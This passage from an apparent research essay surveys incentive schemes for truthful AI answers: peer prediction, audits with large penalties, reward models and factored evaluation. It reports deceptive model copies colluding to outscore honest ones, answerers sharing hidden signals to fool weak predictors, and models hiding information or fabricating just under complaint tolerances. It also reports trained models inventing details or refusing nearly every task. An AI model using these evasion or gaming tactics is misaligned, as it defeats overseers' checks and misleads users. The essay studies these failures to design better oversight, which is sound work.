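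Gao and colleagues used the simpler scheme for peer grading in a large class over three years and report that it worked well.

### A third answer as a yardstick

The multi-item rules also assume that one verdict does not help predict the next. Comparisons of answers break this assumption, because a judge who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this link between comparisons.

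One judge compares A with B, another compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first judge honestly prefers A, then A is probably good and B is probably bad, so C should do better against B than against A. If the first judge picks A, they earn $2 when C beats B and loses to A, pay $2 when C loses to B and beats A, and otherwise get nothing. If they pick B, the gain and loss are swapped.

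A judge who gives random verdicts earns zero on average. The researchers prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium in which all judges use the same strategy pays more. Each judge needs to make only one comparison.

The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most judges prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority must prefer A to C. The dinner example breaks this condition because curry beat soup, soup beat an omelette and an omelette beat curry. With an omelette as the third dish, a judge who honestly prefers curry to soup would lose 67 cents on average, but would earn 67 cents on average by claiming to prefer soup.

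The rule also assumes that judges are alike before they see the answers. The researchers consider this reasonable when judges rate the quality of a model's answers, but they warn that it may fail for political opinions. They don't account for the effort that judging takes. Like the other rules, this one can pay judges more for always picking the longer answer than for judging carefully. If careful judges are right 70% of the time on every pair, and C is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst of the three answers, they earn an average of 11 cents, while judges who always pick the longer answer earn 67 cents.

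The researchers tested the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of the people would have received positive pay for their real rankings, compared with about half when random choices replaced everyone's comparisons. The researchers had chosen similar people to limit violations of transitivity. The test also shows only that the rule can detect real preferences, not that it would keep paid judges reading the answers, because random choices are easier to beat than a shortcut that judges share.

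### Rewarding an answer for predicting other answers

Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction to reward the answerers themselves. Their method requires several answers to the same question and at least one other model to act as a predictor. They call this model an expert, although it can be very weak.

The predictor estimates how likely another answerer is to write the answer b that it actually wrote. It does this once with only the question to go on, and once after seeing answer a. Answer a earns the gain in log-probability:

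score of a = sum over other answers b and all predictors of [ln P(b given a) − ln P(b)].

In the bridge example, suppose the other answerer wrote "Not yet", and the predictor gives that answer a 20% probability based on the question alone. Given an answer that explains the two undecided supports, the predictor raises the probability to 60%, so the explanation earns ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. A false claim that all eight supports are sound might lower the probability to 10% and so earn ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69.

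Before each prediction, the researchers show the predictor three earlier questions with each answerer's replies, so that it can learn how the other answerer tends to respond. They then measure the probability it gives to every word of the real answer, including the reasoning, instead of having it write a guess. With the reasoning, an answer is typically 300 to 1,000 words long.

Intuitively, a well-informed answer is more useful for predicting a badly informed one than the reverse. Someone who has solved a difficult problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong has little idea what the solution looks like.

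The first of two theorems assumes that answerers and predictors all start with the same beliefs about which answers tend to occur together. Under this assumption, no answerer or predictor can gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. This is because an honest answer's expected score measures how much information it carries about the other answers, and a basic result in information theory shows that disguising an answer cannot increase that information.

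The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided they come from the same population and their differences are bounded. With enough answerers and predictors, it is very likely that nobody can gain more than a small amount, ε, by being dishonest. A lie that would fool one predictor is less useful against a large and varied group.

The number of answerers and predictors sufficient for the theorem to hold can be very large, depending on ε, the number of possible answers, and two limits on how far beliefs can vary. If the limits add up to 5 and ε is 0.5, both in natural-log units, and the theorem has to hold with 95% probability, its formula gives about 720 answerers and 720 predictors for a question with four options. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it gives nearly 800,000 of each. These numbers are guaranteed to be sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. The main training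 experiment used only four answerers and one predictor, so the theorem provides little support for it.

### Recovering truthfulness after training for deception

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law, medicine and general knowledge. They rewrote every question to require an answer in the model's own words, and used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy. Four copies of Llama 3.1 answered the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive. Each copy had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The predictor was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many.

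The researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it by direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs, each containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. This recovered most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed. Scoring answers with the tiny predictor worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge them directly.

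But the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that had not first learned to deceive. The experiment shows that the scores can undo deliberate deception, though it is much weaker evidence that they would make an already honest model more accurate.

In other tests, the researchers scored answers from models that were told to be honest or deceptive but not trained further. Peer prediction still worked when the answerers were more than 100 times larger than the predictor, far beyond the gap at which model judges did worse than guessing. The researchers found the same trend with Wen and colleagues' reading model, which had become more misleading through training, not through instructions to deceive.

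The researchers explain the result by comparing the predictor to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from a witness, but one who can't must rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more damage. The method also seems to get worse as the predictor gets better. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for answerers with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

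| Parameters in predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are low by construction, and that comparing averages across whole subjects gives a correlation of 0.50. They advise developers to try several predictors on questions with known answers and keep the best. This is sensible, but the method then still needs some answer key, and a predictor chosen on easy questions may not be the best for hard ones.

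### Shared beliefs, honest predictors and collusion

Results across subjects suggest that the assumption of shared beliefs matters. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that people and models disagree less about how to approach scientific questions, which would bring those subjects closer to meeting the theorems' conditions. The bridge question is more like general knowledge, because answering it depends on knowing one fact rather than on reasoning that several answerers could repeat.

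The paper is inconsistent about whether predictors have to be honest. It lists not needing honest predictors as one of the method's advantages, but the caption to its main diagram reads "experts are assumed to be honest". The two claims are compatible in theory if developers also use the logarithmic scoring rule to reward predictors for honest probabilities. But the experiments did not use those rewards. The researchers instead assumed the predictors were honest, relying on weak models having little tendency to deceive.

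Neither theorem covers answerers who deceive together. In one test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest copies scored higher when one or two were deceptive, and the results were unclear when three were. With that smaller predictor, a copy that switched from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same would have raised its score on average, however many of the others were deceptive.

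Answerers can also exploit a weak predictor. Suppose two answerers learn to end every answer with a six-digit number calculated from the words of the question. A small predictor can't do the calculation, so it gives the right number a probability of one in a million. Once it has seen the number in one answer, it can predict the same number in the other. The gain is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, which is over 12 times what the honest bridge answer earned. Gao and colleagues use a similar calculation to show that judges can almost always find a shared signal. Models are unlikely to learn this exact trick in training, but stock phrases and standard examples that strong models tend to choose for the same question would work the same way.

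### Peer Elicitation Games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reward judges for agreeing with one another. One model writes answers, and the judges, several models built by different developers, label each answer correct or incorrect. The answering model is told whether to write a correct or an incorrect answer, and is rewarded if most of the judges give the answer the matching label.

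The method pays two judges by splitting their tasks in half and making a table for each half. Each table counts how often both judges said "correct" (w), how often only the first did (x), how often only the second did (y), and how often neither did (z). The score for each half is the table's determinant, w × z − x × y, and the payment is the product of the two scores. A judge who always says "correct" makes two of the four counts zero, so the score is zero.

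The researchers prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, honest labels maximise a judge's expected payment whatever the other judges do. They report accuracy more than 10% higher than with existing methods on several standard tests, and say that models with 7 billion parameters could match or beat one with 65 billion. Without retraining the models, the method adjusts how likely each one is to give each label or answer, and keeps these probabilities close to those of a reference model that is supposed to be truthful already. Some of the honesty may therefore come from the reference model and not from the payments.

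Judges can score well by using length here too. With 100 tasks in each half and half the answers correct, two careful judges who are right 70% of the time typically produce counts of 29, 21, 21 and 29, for a score of 400. Judges who call the 50 longest answers in each half correct produce counts of 50, 0, 0 and 50, for a score of 2,500. The proof assumes that each judge has a single private opinion of each answer, so it doesn't cover features that all the judges can see, such as length.

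The method also differs from that of Qiu and colleagues in what it teaches the answerer. It rewards whatever most of the judges accept, including errors that most of them share. Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out this majority effect by using answerers from different model families and by testing groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answerers. Weak predictors still did well in both cases.

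### When everyone lacks the same page

Answerers can agree on a false answer without colluding if they share a false belief. Four models might all have read the same news article and believe that inspectors had cleared the bridge. Each model's answer would help a predictor guess the others, and each model would be honest as Qiu and colleagues' theorems define it, because it reports what it believes. The answer of a fifth model that had read page 140 would help less in predicting the other four. Using models from different developers helps only if their mistakes differ, and developers train on much of the same public text.

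Judges have the same problem when they are all missing the same context. Suppose a company pays judges to pick the correct answer about each of many technical reports. The more confident answer is correct half the time, and judges who haven't read a report sincerely prefer the confident answer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two such judges always agree and earn 0.50 each. A judge who spends days reading every report and always picks the correct answer agrees with them only half the time and earns nothing.

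If a share t of the other judges read the reports, a reader earns 0.5 × t on average and a non-reader earns 0.5 × (1 − t). Reading therefore earns more only if more than half of the other judges already do it, even before counting the time it takes. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's own model, by contrast, any chance of being paired with a trusted judge was enough to make careful honesty essentially the only equilibrium.

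## Rare thorough checks with large penalties

A small chance of facing a judge who has read the report can also deter an answerer from lying, if the penalty for failing that judge is large enough. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight* proposal applies this idea to cases where the answerer knows something about its answer that the judge can't normally find out. The developer needs a check that catches bad answers with some probability p, which can be very small. When the check catches a bad answer, the answerer receives a penalty proportional to 1/p.

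### Setting the penalty

In Saunders's example, a developer gives a model a library and asks it for an original critical analysis of some topic. The judge can read only a small part of the library. Suppose the judge reads 10 of its 1,000 books, chosen at random after the model has answered, and always recognises copying from a book they have read. If the model copied from one book, the judge has a 1% chance of catching it.

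Let an undetected copy earn 1, an honest refusal earn 0, and a detected copy cost L. Copying then earns an average of

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × L,

which is below zero only if L is more than 99. In general, if an undetected bad answer earns g, the penalty must exceed g × (1 − p)/p.

Saunders compares copying with refusing because refusing is always possible. If the model can write an original analysis that earns 0.6, a penalty above 39 is enough to make copying the worse choice. If writing the original also takes effort worth 0.1, the penalty must exceed 49. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) includes effort in its condition for deterring false reports, although the printed formula swaps the two effort terms.

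For the bridge question, a judge who reads 10 random pages of the 200-page report has a 5% chance of reading page 140, so the penalty for a false answer must exceed 19. Reading the whole report for one question in 20 takes the same time on average and gives the same 5% chance, but the judge then reads page 140 in context.

### From Bentham to Becker

Saunders takes his rule from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham argued that the profit from a crime is usually more certain and more immediate than the punishment, so the punishment has to be larger to compensate. For habitual crimes that are hard to detect, such as counterfeiting coins, he wanted the punishment to outweigh the profit from earlier undetected offences too. In the library example, both arguments lead to a penalty of 99, because for every copy the judge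 catches, 99 others earn 1 each.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) turned this into an economic theory. People commit a crime if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. If they care only about average gains, deterrence depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the fine. Police and courts cost money, while a fine moves money from one person to another. The cheapest policy is therefore to make convictions extremely rare and fines extremely large.

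Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, list reasons why rare but severe punishment may fail in practice. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, offenders may be unable to pay, and the public may consider the penalties unfair. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of punishment. He explains this by supposing that offenders like risk.

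Inability to pay a large fine would matter for human answerers. Few experts who earn $100 for an answer would accept a possible fine of $9,900, but a company could refuse to hire them again if it caught them lying. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) shows that exclusion deters only people who expect to gain at least 1/p times as much from future rounds as from a successful lie, where p is the chance of a check. If p is 1%, an expert must expect future gains of at least 100 times what a lie earns, so the threat stops working towards the end of a contract.

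The paper's solution is to check more often as the expert's remaining gains shrink. An expert who expects to gain 0.5 a round over 1,000 rounds would have about a 0.4% chance of being checked in a round near the middle, and would almost certainly be checked at the end. That adds up to only about 15 checks over all the rounds.

### What false alarms cost

Large penalties also fall on honest answers when the judge wrongly accuses them. With a penalty of 99 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest answer worth 1 loses an average of 0.001 × (99 + 1), or 0.1. The judge compares each answer with 10 books, so to keep the rate that low it can make only about one false accusation in 10,000 comparisons.

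An honest answer worth less than about 0.1 now earns less than a refusal, so training would favour refusing. If the false alarm rate rises to 1%, honest answers and copies earn the same average reward. A larger penalty would not make their average rewards differ, because both would receive it equally often.

One way to protect honest answerers is to penalise them only when their rate of alarms exceeds a tolerance. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies this for language models acting as merchants, whose reputations depend on customers' complaints. The tolerance is set a margin above the rate of false complaints, and a merchant can hide some fabrications within it. The share it can hide is

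margin × false complaint rate / (detection rate − false complaint rate).

If the margin were 20% and customers complained about 5% of honest claims and 50% of fabrications, a merchant could fabricate about 2% of its claims without penalty. If customers detected only 10% of fabrications, it could fabricate 20%. In the experiments, models told to exploit the margin misjudged it and fabricated 47% to 77% of the time, which ruined their reputations. A model that judged the margin more accurately could do more harm before triggering a penalty.

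### Learning from a penalty that rarely comes

A model that copies 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never being penalised. In that case, every copy earns 1 and training makes copying more likely. The model would have to copy 459 times to have a 99% chance of receiving at least one penalty.

Even a single penalty is little evidence of the average reward. According to a comment on Saunders's proposal, the number of examples a learner needs is roughly the variance of the reward divided by the square of the acceptable error. With a penalty of 99, the variance is 99, so estimating the average reward for copying to within 0.1 takes about 9,900 copies. Making detection rarer and raising the penalty to match increases this number.

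The same commenter warns that if p is below one in a billion, the penalty will probably never appear in training, and the model will turn out the same as it would without the rule. This is a serious problem for one of Saunders's more general versions, in which the judge reads random strings of text hoping one explains how the answer is deceptive, because even a particular seven-letter string would come up only once in about 8 billion tries.

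A reply in the discussion argues that a sufficiently intelligent answerer could understand the rule and calculate the expected penalty without receiving it. The commenter objects that a model trained by reinforcement learning gets its goals from the rewards it receives, so training has to include the large penalties. Developers could show the model prepared examples of copying with the right penalties attached, but it might learn to avoid only the methods in those examples. Another suggestion is to let the model check during training whether a particular book would expose a particular answer.

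### Shakespeare or an obscure blog post

Saunders noticed that the rule also distorts the choices of an answerer that is trying to be honest. A model that hasn't read the whole library could write something original that happens to resemble an existing book. The model would therefore be safer writing about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare, even if people would find an analysis of Shakespeare more valuable.

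Suppose either analysis is worth 1 and has a 5% chance of accidentally resembling earlier work. If the Shakespeare analysis did, it would match 20 books, while the blog analysis would match only one. The judge, who reads 10 books, would have about an 18% chance of detecting the Shakespeare resemblance and a 1% chance of detecting the blog one. With a penalty of 99, the average loss is 0.92 for Shakespeare and 0.05 for the blog. The model would choose the blog unless the judge valued the Shakespeare analysis at almost 1.9.

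The two analyses are equally likely to resemble earlier work. The rule favours the blog only because the blog's faults are harder to find, which is the opposite of what a judge would want. Saunders would prefer the model to minimise the chance of breaking the rule, whether or not a breach is easy to detect.

He fixes this by setting the penalty separately for each fault. If the answerer loses k/p in total when a fault is detected, its average loss is k times the chance that the answer breaks the rule, because p cancels out. With k = 1, the answerer loses about 5.4 on detection for Shakespeare and 100 for the blog, and its average loss is 0.05 for each analysis. The developer can raise k to make the answerer give up more quality for a lower chance of copying.

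But the judge would have to know p for each fault. A judge who finds one matching book among the 10 can't tell whether the library contains one match or 20 without reading the rest. Saunders calls the assumption unrealistic and suggests using a low estimate of p instead. With an estimate of 5% for Shakespeare, the penalty for detection is 20, so the average loss falls from 0.92 to 0.18. Deliberate copying remains unprofitable, but the model still has some reason to avoid Shakespeare.

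The repair also penalises obvious plagiarism relatively lightly. A participant in the discussion points out that a model that expects the judge to mistake its original work for a copy of an obscure book might deliberately copy a famous one to reduce the penalty. The model would still do better by refusing, and the judge would at least notice the copying. Another suggestion is to choose some obviously acceptable answers in advance and penalise an answer only if more books count against it than count against those answers on average. This would protect original work on popular subjects, but a poor choice of examples could also protect copies.

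### Frequent small fines in a training experiment

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested how often to check when the expected penalty is held constant. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on rewards from a small reward model. For a random share of answers, they replaced that reward with the average score from two larger reward models, which stood in for a thorough judge. If the small reward model had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance, they also penalized the trained model in proportion to the excess.

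The researchers multiplied the fine by a larger number when checks were rarer. Two other language models then compared the model's answers from before and after this training.

| Share of answers checked | Fine multiplier | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Checking only 2% of answers, even with the largest fines, was hardly better than not checking, which contradicts the prediction that only the expected fine matters. The researchers partly attribute this to an uneven training signal, in which a few heavily fined answers dominated each update. Checks without fines helped less than checks with them, so the gain did not come only from using better scores on the checked answers. Raising the share of answers checked from 5% to 20% added less than a point.

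These checks were much more frequent than the one-in-a-billion chances Saunders was willing to consider, and the thorough judge was a pair of reward models. The experiment therefore supports frequent small penalties for small models, but it doesn't show how larger models would respond or whether any rate of checking makes answers true.

### Choosing which answers to check

A judge could save effort by checking only suspicious answers. Wang and colleagues tried this by checking an answer whenever one small reward model rated it much higher than another did. Each of these checks improved the win rate about as much as a random check. The rule was meant to select 5% of answers, but the share rose to 8.2% as the answerer changed during training. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, though this could have been chance.

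Checks can also discourage answerers from giving useful information. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. A checker can test such a report by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changes, but it can run only a few tests.

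If the checker mainly tests the parts that the model reports as important, the model scores best by reporting that none are, because even an honest report loses something to random variation in the test. Suppose changing one part alters the answer half the time, and the checker tries three changes. A model that correctly reports 0.5 loses an average of 0.083 under the researchers' scoring rule, while a model that reports zero for every part avoids the test and loses nothing.

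The researchers prove that testing every part with a fixed probability makes honest reporting the best choice. They recommend a compromise that reserves some tests for parts chosen without regard to the report. When they told five commercial language models the payoffs, the models switched almost completely between hiding and honest reporting as the testing rule changed. In the bridge example, a judge who checked only answers with page references would give the answerer a reason to omit the references.

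### When penalties make checkers relax

The person or model doing the checks also needs an incentive to keep checking. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an auditor that earns a reward for each bad answer it catches and loses some reward for each check and each false accusation. If larger penalties make bad answers rarer, the auditor earns less from checking, so it checks less.

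At the equilibrium of their basic game, the share of good answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false accusation).

The answerer's penalty doesn't appear in this formula. If the auditor gains 10 for a catch and loses 1 for each check and 2 for each false accusation, 75% of answers are good. Doubling the gap between the answerer's reward and its penalty halves the rate of checking, but the share of good answers stays at 75%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 100 raises that share to 97%. A company can avoid this problem by fixing the rate of checks in advance and choosing the answers to check at random.

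The researchers also found that training does not reliably settle into this equilibrium, so they adjust both sides' rewards as training proceeds. They tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters that wrote programs while an auditor checked them. The rate of invented or faulty code, which they call hallucination, was 52% lower than with their best alternative. When they trained the programmer without an auditor, it learned to decline almost every task. The result supports training the two together with adjustable rewards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of large penalties or rare checks.

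### Predicting the slow verdict

An alternative rule keeps the thorough checks but removes the large penalties. The developer picks a random sample of answers and has judges evaluate them slowly and carefully. The developer then trains a reward model on those judgments and uses it to score every answer. If a slow evaluation costs ten times as much as producing an answer, a developer who samples fewer than one answer in ten spends less on evaluating answers than on producing them.

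If the reward model can recognise signs of copying, every copied answer loses a little reward, instead of one in 100 losing a lot, which solves much of the problem of rare feedback. The sample should keep including new answers, because training may produce tricks that did not appear in earlier ones.

The reward model learns any systematic errors in the slow verdicts. If the slow judges also lack the inspection report, for example, the model learns to predict their preference for the confident falsehood.

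It can also fail when the slow judges have read the report. Suppose their checks show that confident answers about bridges are right 30% of the time and cautious ones 70%. A reward model without the reports can do little better than give confident answers 0.3 and cautious answers 0.7. Training would then favour caution even about bridges that inspectors had fully cleared. To avoid this, the reward model must be given the relevant report along with the answer, and must be able to use the report.

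Wang and colleagues observed a similar loss of information when they trained small reward models on pairs of answers that larger ones had ranked. The larger models gave clearly lower scores to answers that accepted a user's false suggestion, but the small models scored them about the same as other answers. The training questions rarely included false suggestions, so the small models had little chance to learn the difference.

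The answerers learned different habits depending on which small reward model they were trained with. Answerers trained with one invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, towns and laws. Answerers trained with the other left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

A larger number of slow verdicts reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers used a small reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. When that model had learned from 5,000 pairs, 42% of the apparent improvement was missing from the larger models' scores. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000.

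### When no check can find the fault

The library check works because a judge who has the right book can recognise a copy, and the bridge check works because anyone with a free day can read the report. But a random reviewer might have no chance of finding an error in the particle accelerator whose physics nobody can follow, however long the review takes. The donor choosing a health programme can't check the result until the evidence exists, which may take ten years.

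*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows that the required penalty grows without limit as the chance of detection approaches zero, so any fixed penalty fails once detection is unlikely enough. A lie that gains little but is very hard to detect can therefore be harder to deter than a more profitable lie that is easy to detect. If nobody has enough context to recognise a false answer, the chance of detection is zero and the answerer loses nothing by giving it.

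## Judging an answer through simpler subquestions

A judge who can't recognise a false answer to a hard question may still recognise a false answer to an easier one. Rewards work well for the easier question because the answerer earns the most by getting it right. Ought proposes using those answers to help judge answers to slightly harder questions, and repeating this until a judge can evaluate an answer to the question the user asked.

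### Should I have laser eye surgery?

In Ought's example, someone has to choose between laser eye surgery and glasses. One expert advises against surgery, saying the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it, saying the patient will save enough money and time over ten years to make up for the cost. Someone who knows little about eye surgery can't tell which expert deserves the reward.

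The same person could easily judge answers to the question of which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts mention. If one answer lists appearance, cost and complications, and the other lists fraud and cancer, the judge can read the posts and pick the more accurate list. The table shows how a question of medium difficulty connects this easy question to the hard one.

| Question | First answer | Rival answer | How the judge decides |
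|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery or glasses? | No, the risks outweigh the benefits | Yes, it pays for itself in ten years | Asks which factors matter, how the options compare on them, and what decision follows |
| Which factors should I consider? | Appearance, effectiveness and others | Fraud, mutations and others | Asks which factors the Reddit posts and the latest clinical trial mention |
| Which factors do the ten posts discuss? | Appearance, cost, complications | Fraud, cancer risk | Reads the posts |

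Judging starts with the lowest questions. One judge reads the posts and picks the first list. Another reads the trial and picks the better summary, which, say, mentions effectiveness and complications. The judge of the middle question has read neither source, but can see that "appearance, effectiveness" fits the two winning answers much better than "fraud, mutations" does. The judge at the top now knows which factors matter and can ask how surgery and glasses compare on them.

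Some difficult judgments remain. The judge of the lowest-level subquestion finds out what the Reddit posts discuss, but somebody still has to decide whether Reddit is a reliable source on eye surgery. The best decision also depends on the patient, since someone who hates wearing glasses might accept a risk that another person would refuse.

### Factored evaluation step by step

Ought calls this method factored evaluation. It starts with a question, two rival answers, and limits on how much each judge may read and how many subquestions each may ask. In Ought's 2019 experiments, the limits were 650 characters and six subquestions.

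1. A new judge reads the question and the two answers.
2. The judge either picks an answer or asks a subquestion.
3. If the judge asks a subquestion, the answerers write two rival answers to it, and another new judge starts at step 1 with that pair.
4. The first judge receives the winning answer and returns to step 2. A judge with no subquestions left must pick.
5. Each time a judge picks between answers a and b, the author of a earns C(a, b) and the author of b earns C(b, a).

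The procedure ends only if every chain of subquestions reaches a judge who decides without asking another subquestion. A developer can guarantee this by setting a maximum number of levels.

Each subquestion goes to a new judge because a single judge who followed every chain of subquestions would gradually read most of the text. The method would then be of little use for a text too long for anyone to read. A new judge also lacks the earlier context, so each subquestion must make sense on its own. For example, a judge can't answer "Is that risk serious?" without being told which risk.

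The answerers earn a reward for every comparison in the tree, and each reward depends only on the verdict in that comparison. If the answerer recommending surgery were rewarded only for winning the top question, it would gain by leaving complications out of its summary of the Reddit posts. A separate reward for the summary gives it a reason to report them.

### Why honest answers should win

The argument is by induction, which proves a claim for the simplest case and then shows that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. A question is level 0 if a judge can decide it without help, level 1 if a judge can decide it after getting good answers to some level-0 questions, and so on.

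On level 0, the judge picks the better answer, so an answerer that wants the reward gives the best answer it can. Suppose the same is true of every level up to n. A judge on level n + 1 asks subquestions from lower levels and receives good answers, so it can pick the better answer to the original question. Answerers then do best by answering honestly on level n + 1 too. Repeating this step extends the result to every level.

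For the bridge question, the judge could ask, "What in the report most strongly suggests that the bridge isn't ready for lorries?" One answerer quotes the passage on page 140 about the two undecided supports, and the other quotes a remark about peeling paint. A new judge can tell which quote is more relevant without reading the report. The subquestion therefore rewards answerers for revealing the evidence against answer A.

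The argument first assumes that suitable subquestions exist. The donor who must wait ten years for the results of a health programme can't get them today by asking subquestions. For the particle accelerator whose physics nobody can follow, the subquestions would have to break the physics into steps a person could check.

It also assumes that judges find these subquestions. A judge who asks only whether the bridge's deck is safe according to the report will get a true "yes" and may still pick the false answer. Judges can ask the answerers to propose a procedure for deciding, and these proposals then compete like any other answers. Ought lists this among several promising strategies but considers none of them sufficient on its own.

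A judge must also be able to check each step alone, using only the short texts and sub-answers provided. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that current proposals assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. They expect experts to still disagree about some parts.

The order of training also matters, because the answerer has to learn the easy questions before judges can rely on it for the harder ones. An untrained answerer may give two bad answers even to a level-0 question, and the better of the two won't help the judge at the level above.

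Finally, the argument assumes that judges pick the better answer whenever they can. Under that assumption, answerers have a reason to be honest, but the argument gives judges no reason to pick the better answer.

### Who pays the judges inside the tree

A judge deep in the tree of subquestions sees only a small question and may never learn what the user asked. Judges gain by deciding immediately if the company pays a flat fee per verdict, and by asking pointless subquestions if it pays for each one.

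Checking a judge's work is easier here than for a whole answer. The company can prepare a gold question about ten Reddit posts in a few minutes, and a reviewer can check a verdict by reading the same 650 characters as the judge. The reviewer can also check the top verdict fairly quickly by starting from the same sub-answers, but that check only tests whether the judge used those answers sensibly. To find out whether the judge asked the right subquestions, the company would have to give the same pair to a second judge, who could ask different ones.

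The company also has to choose which verdicts to review. Agarwal and colleagues describe a scheme for checking answers that could also be used for verdicts. A cheap auditor flags suspicious cases, and a more expensive judge reviews all of those plus a random share ρ (rho) of the rest. An auditor can't hide errors by flagging nothing, because some unflagged cases are still reviewed.

Flagged cases are overrepresented among those reviewed, so the company has to count each randomly chosen case 1/ρ times. Suppose the auditor flags 10 verdicts out of 100, and the reviewer finds that 6 of them are wrong. The reviewer also checks a tenth of the other 90 (ρ = 0.1) and finds one wrong verdict. That one counts as 10, which gives an estimate of 16 wrong verdicts in 100. Without the correction, the company would estimate an error rate of 37%, because 7 of the 19 reviewed verdicts are wrong.

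The reviewer needs an incentive too. The company could turn "Did this judge pick the better answer?" into another question with two rival answers, but it would still have to trust the people at the top, as it would with levels of experts. Factored evaluation makes those people easier to trust, because they need to check only short steps and don't have to be experts on eye surgery.

### How one mistake can spread

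Suppose every judge asks three subquestions and has a 1% chance of picking the wrong answer even when all three sub-answers are right. In the worst case, a single wrong sub-answer misleads the judge above. If e is the chance of error on one level, the chance on the next level up is therefore at most

1% + 3 × e.

This bound grows from 1% to 4%, 13% and 40% over three levels, because the number of judges grows from 1 to 4, 13 and 40 and each judge adds a 1% chance of a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 judges makes one is lower, at 33%. A fourth level would raise the bound to 121%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. If every judge used Ought's full allowance of six subquestions, the bound would reach 43% after two levels.

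Ought planned to reduce errors by giving the same subtask to several people and having them vote. If three judges are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%.

The table gives the bound on error with and without voting.

| Levels of subquestions | Comparisons | Bound with one judge each | Bound with three voters each |
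|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 13 | 13% | 0.39% |
| 3 | 40 | 40% | 1.2% |

With three voters for each of the 40 comparisons, the tree needs 120 judges if all three voters see the same sub-answers. If each voter asked three subquestions of their own, it would need 2,460.

Another way to combine judgments is to give sceptics more weight. In an experiment on arguments about film reviews, Ought (2020) asked at least four people how likely each step was to be valid. Ratings of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% have an average of 25% but a 25th percentile of 17.5%. A rule based on the 25th percentile accepts a step only if even the more sceptical judges find it fairly convincing.

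### When voting doesn't help

Voting works only if judges make different mistakes. If half of the 1% error rate comes from questions that mislead every judge and the rest is random, the bound for 40 comparisons with three voters is about 20%, and adding more voters barely changes it.

When most judges are wrong, voting makes the result worse. If 73% of judges who haven't read the bridge report pick the false answer, a panel of three picks it 82% of the time. Factored evaluation is supposed to prevent this by showing the judges page 140 before they vote, but it fails if none of them asks about the supports.

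Judges also made shared mistakes in the film-review experiment. Ought found nine cases in which judges had accepted a false claim, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Each judge saw the evidence the argument offered, so they could all miss the same gap.

Using different model judges may not solve the problem either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that such judges share a blind spot when they have no reference answer and it is harder to verify an answer than to find a plausible one. It proposes having the judge commit to an answer before using the one under review. In the eye surgery example, the judge at the bottom could list the factors in the Reddit posts before seeing the rival lists. The judge at the top usually can't do this, because the tree is meant for questions that judge can't answer alone.

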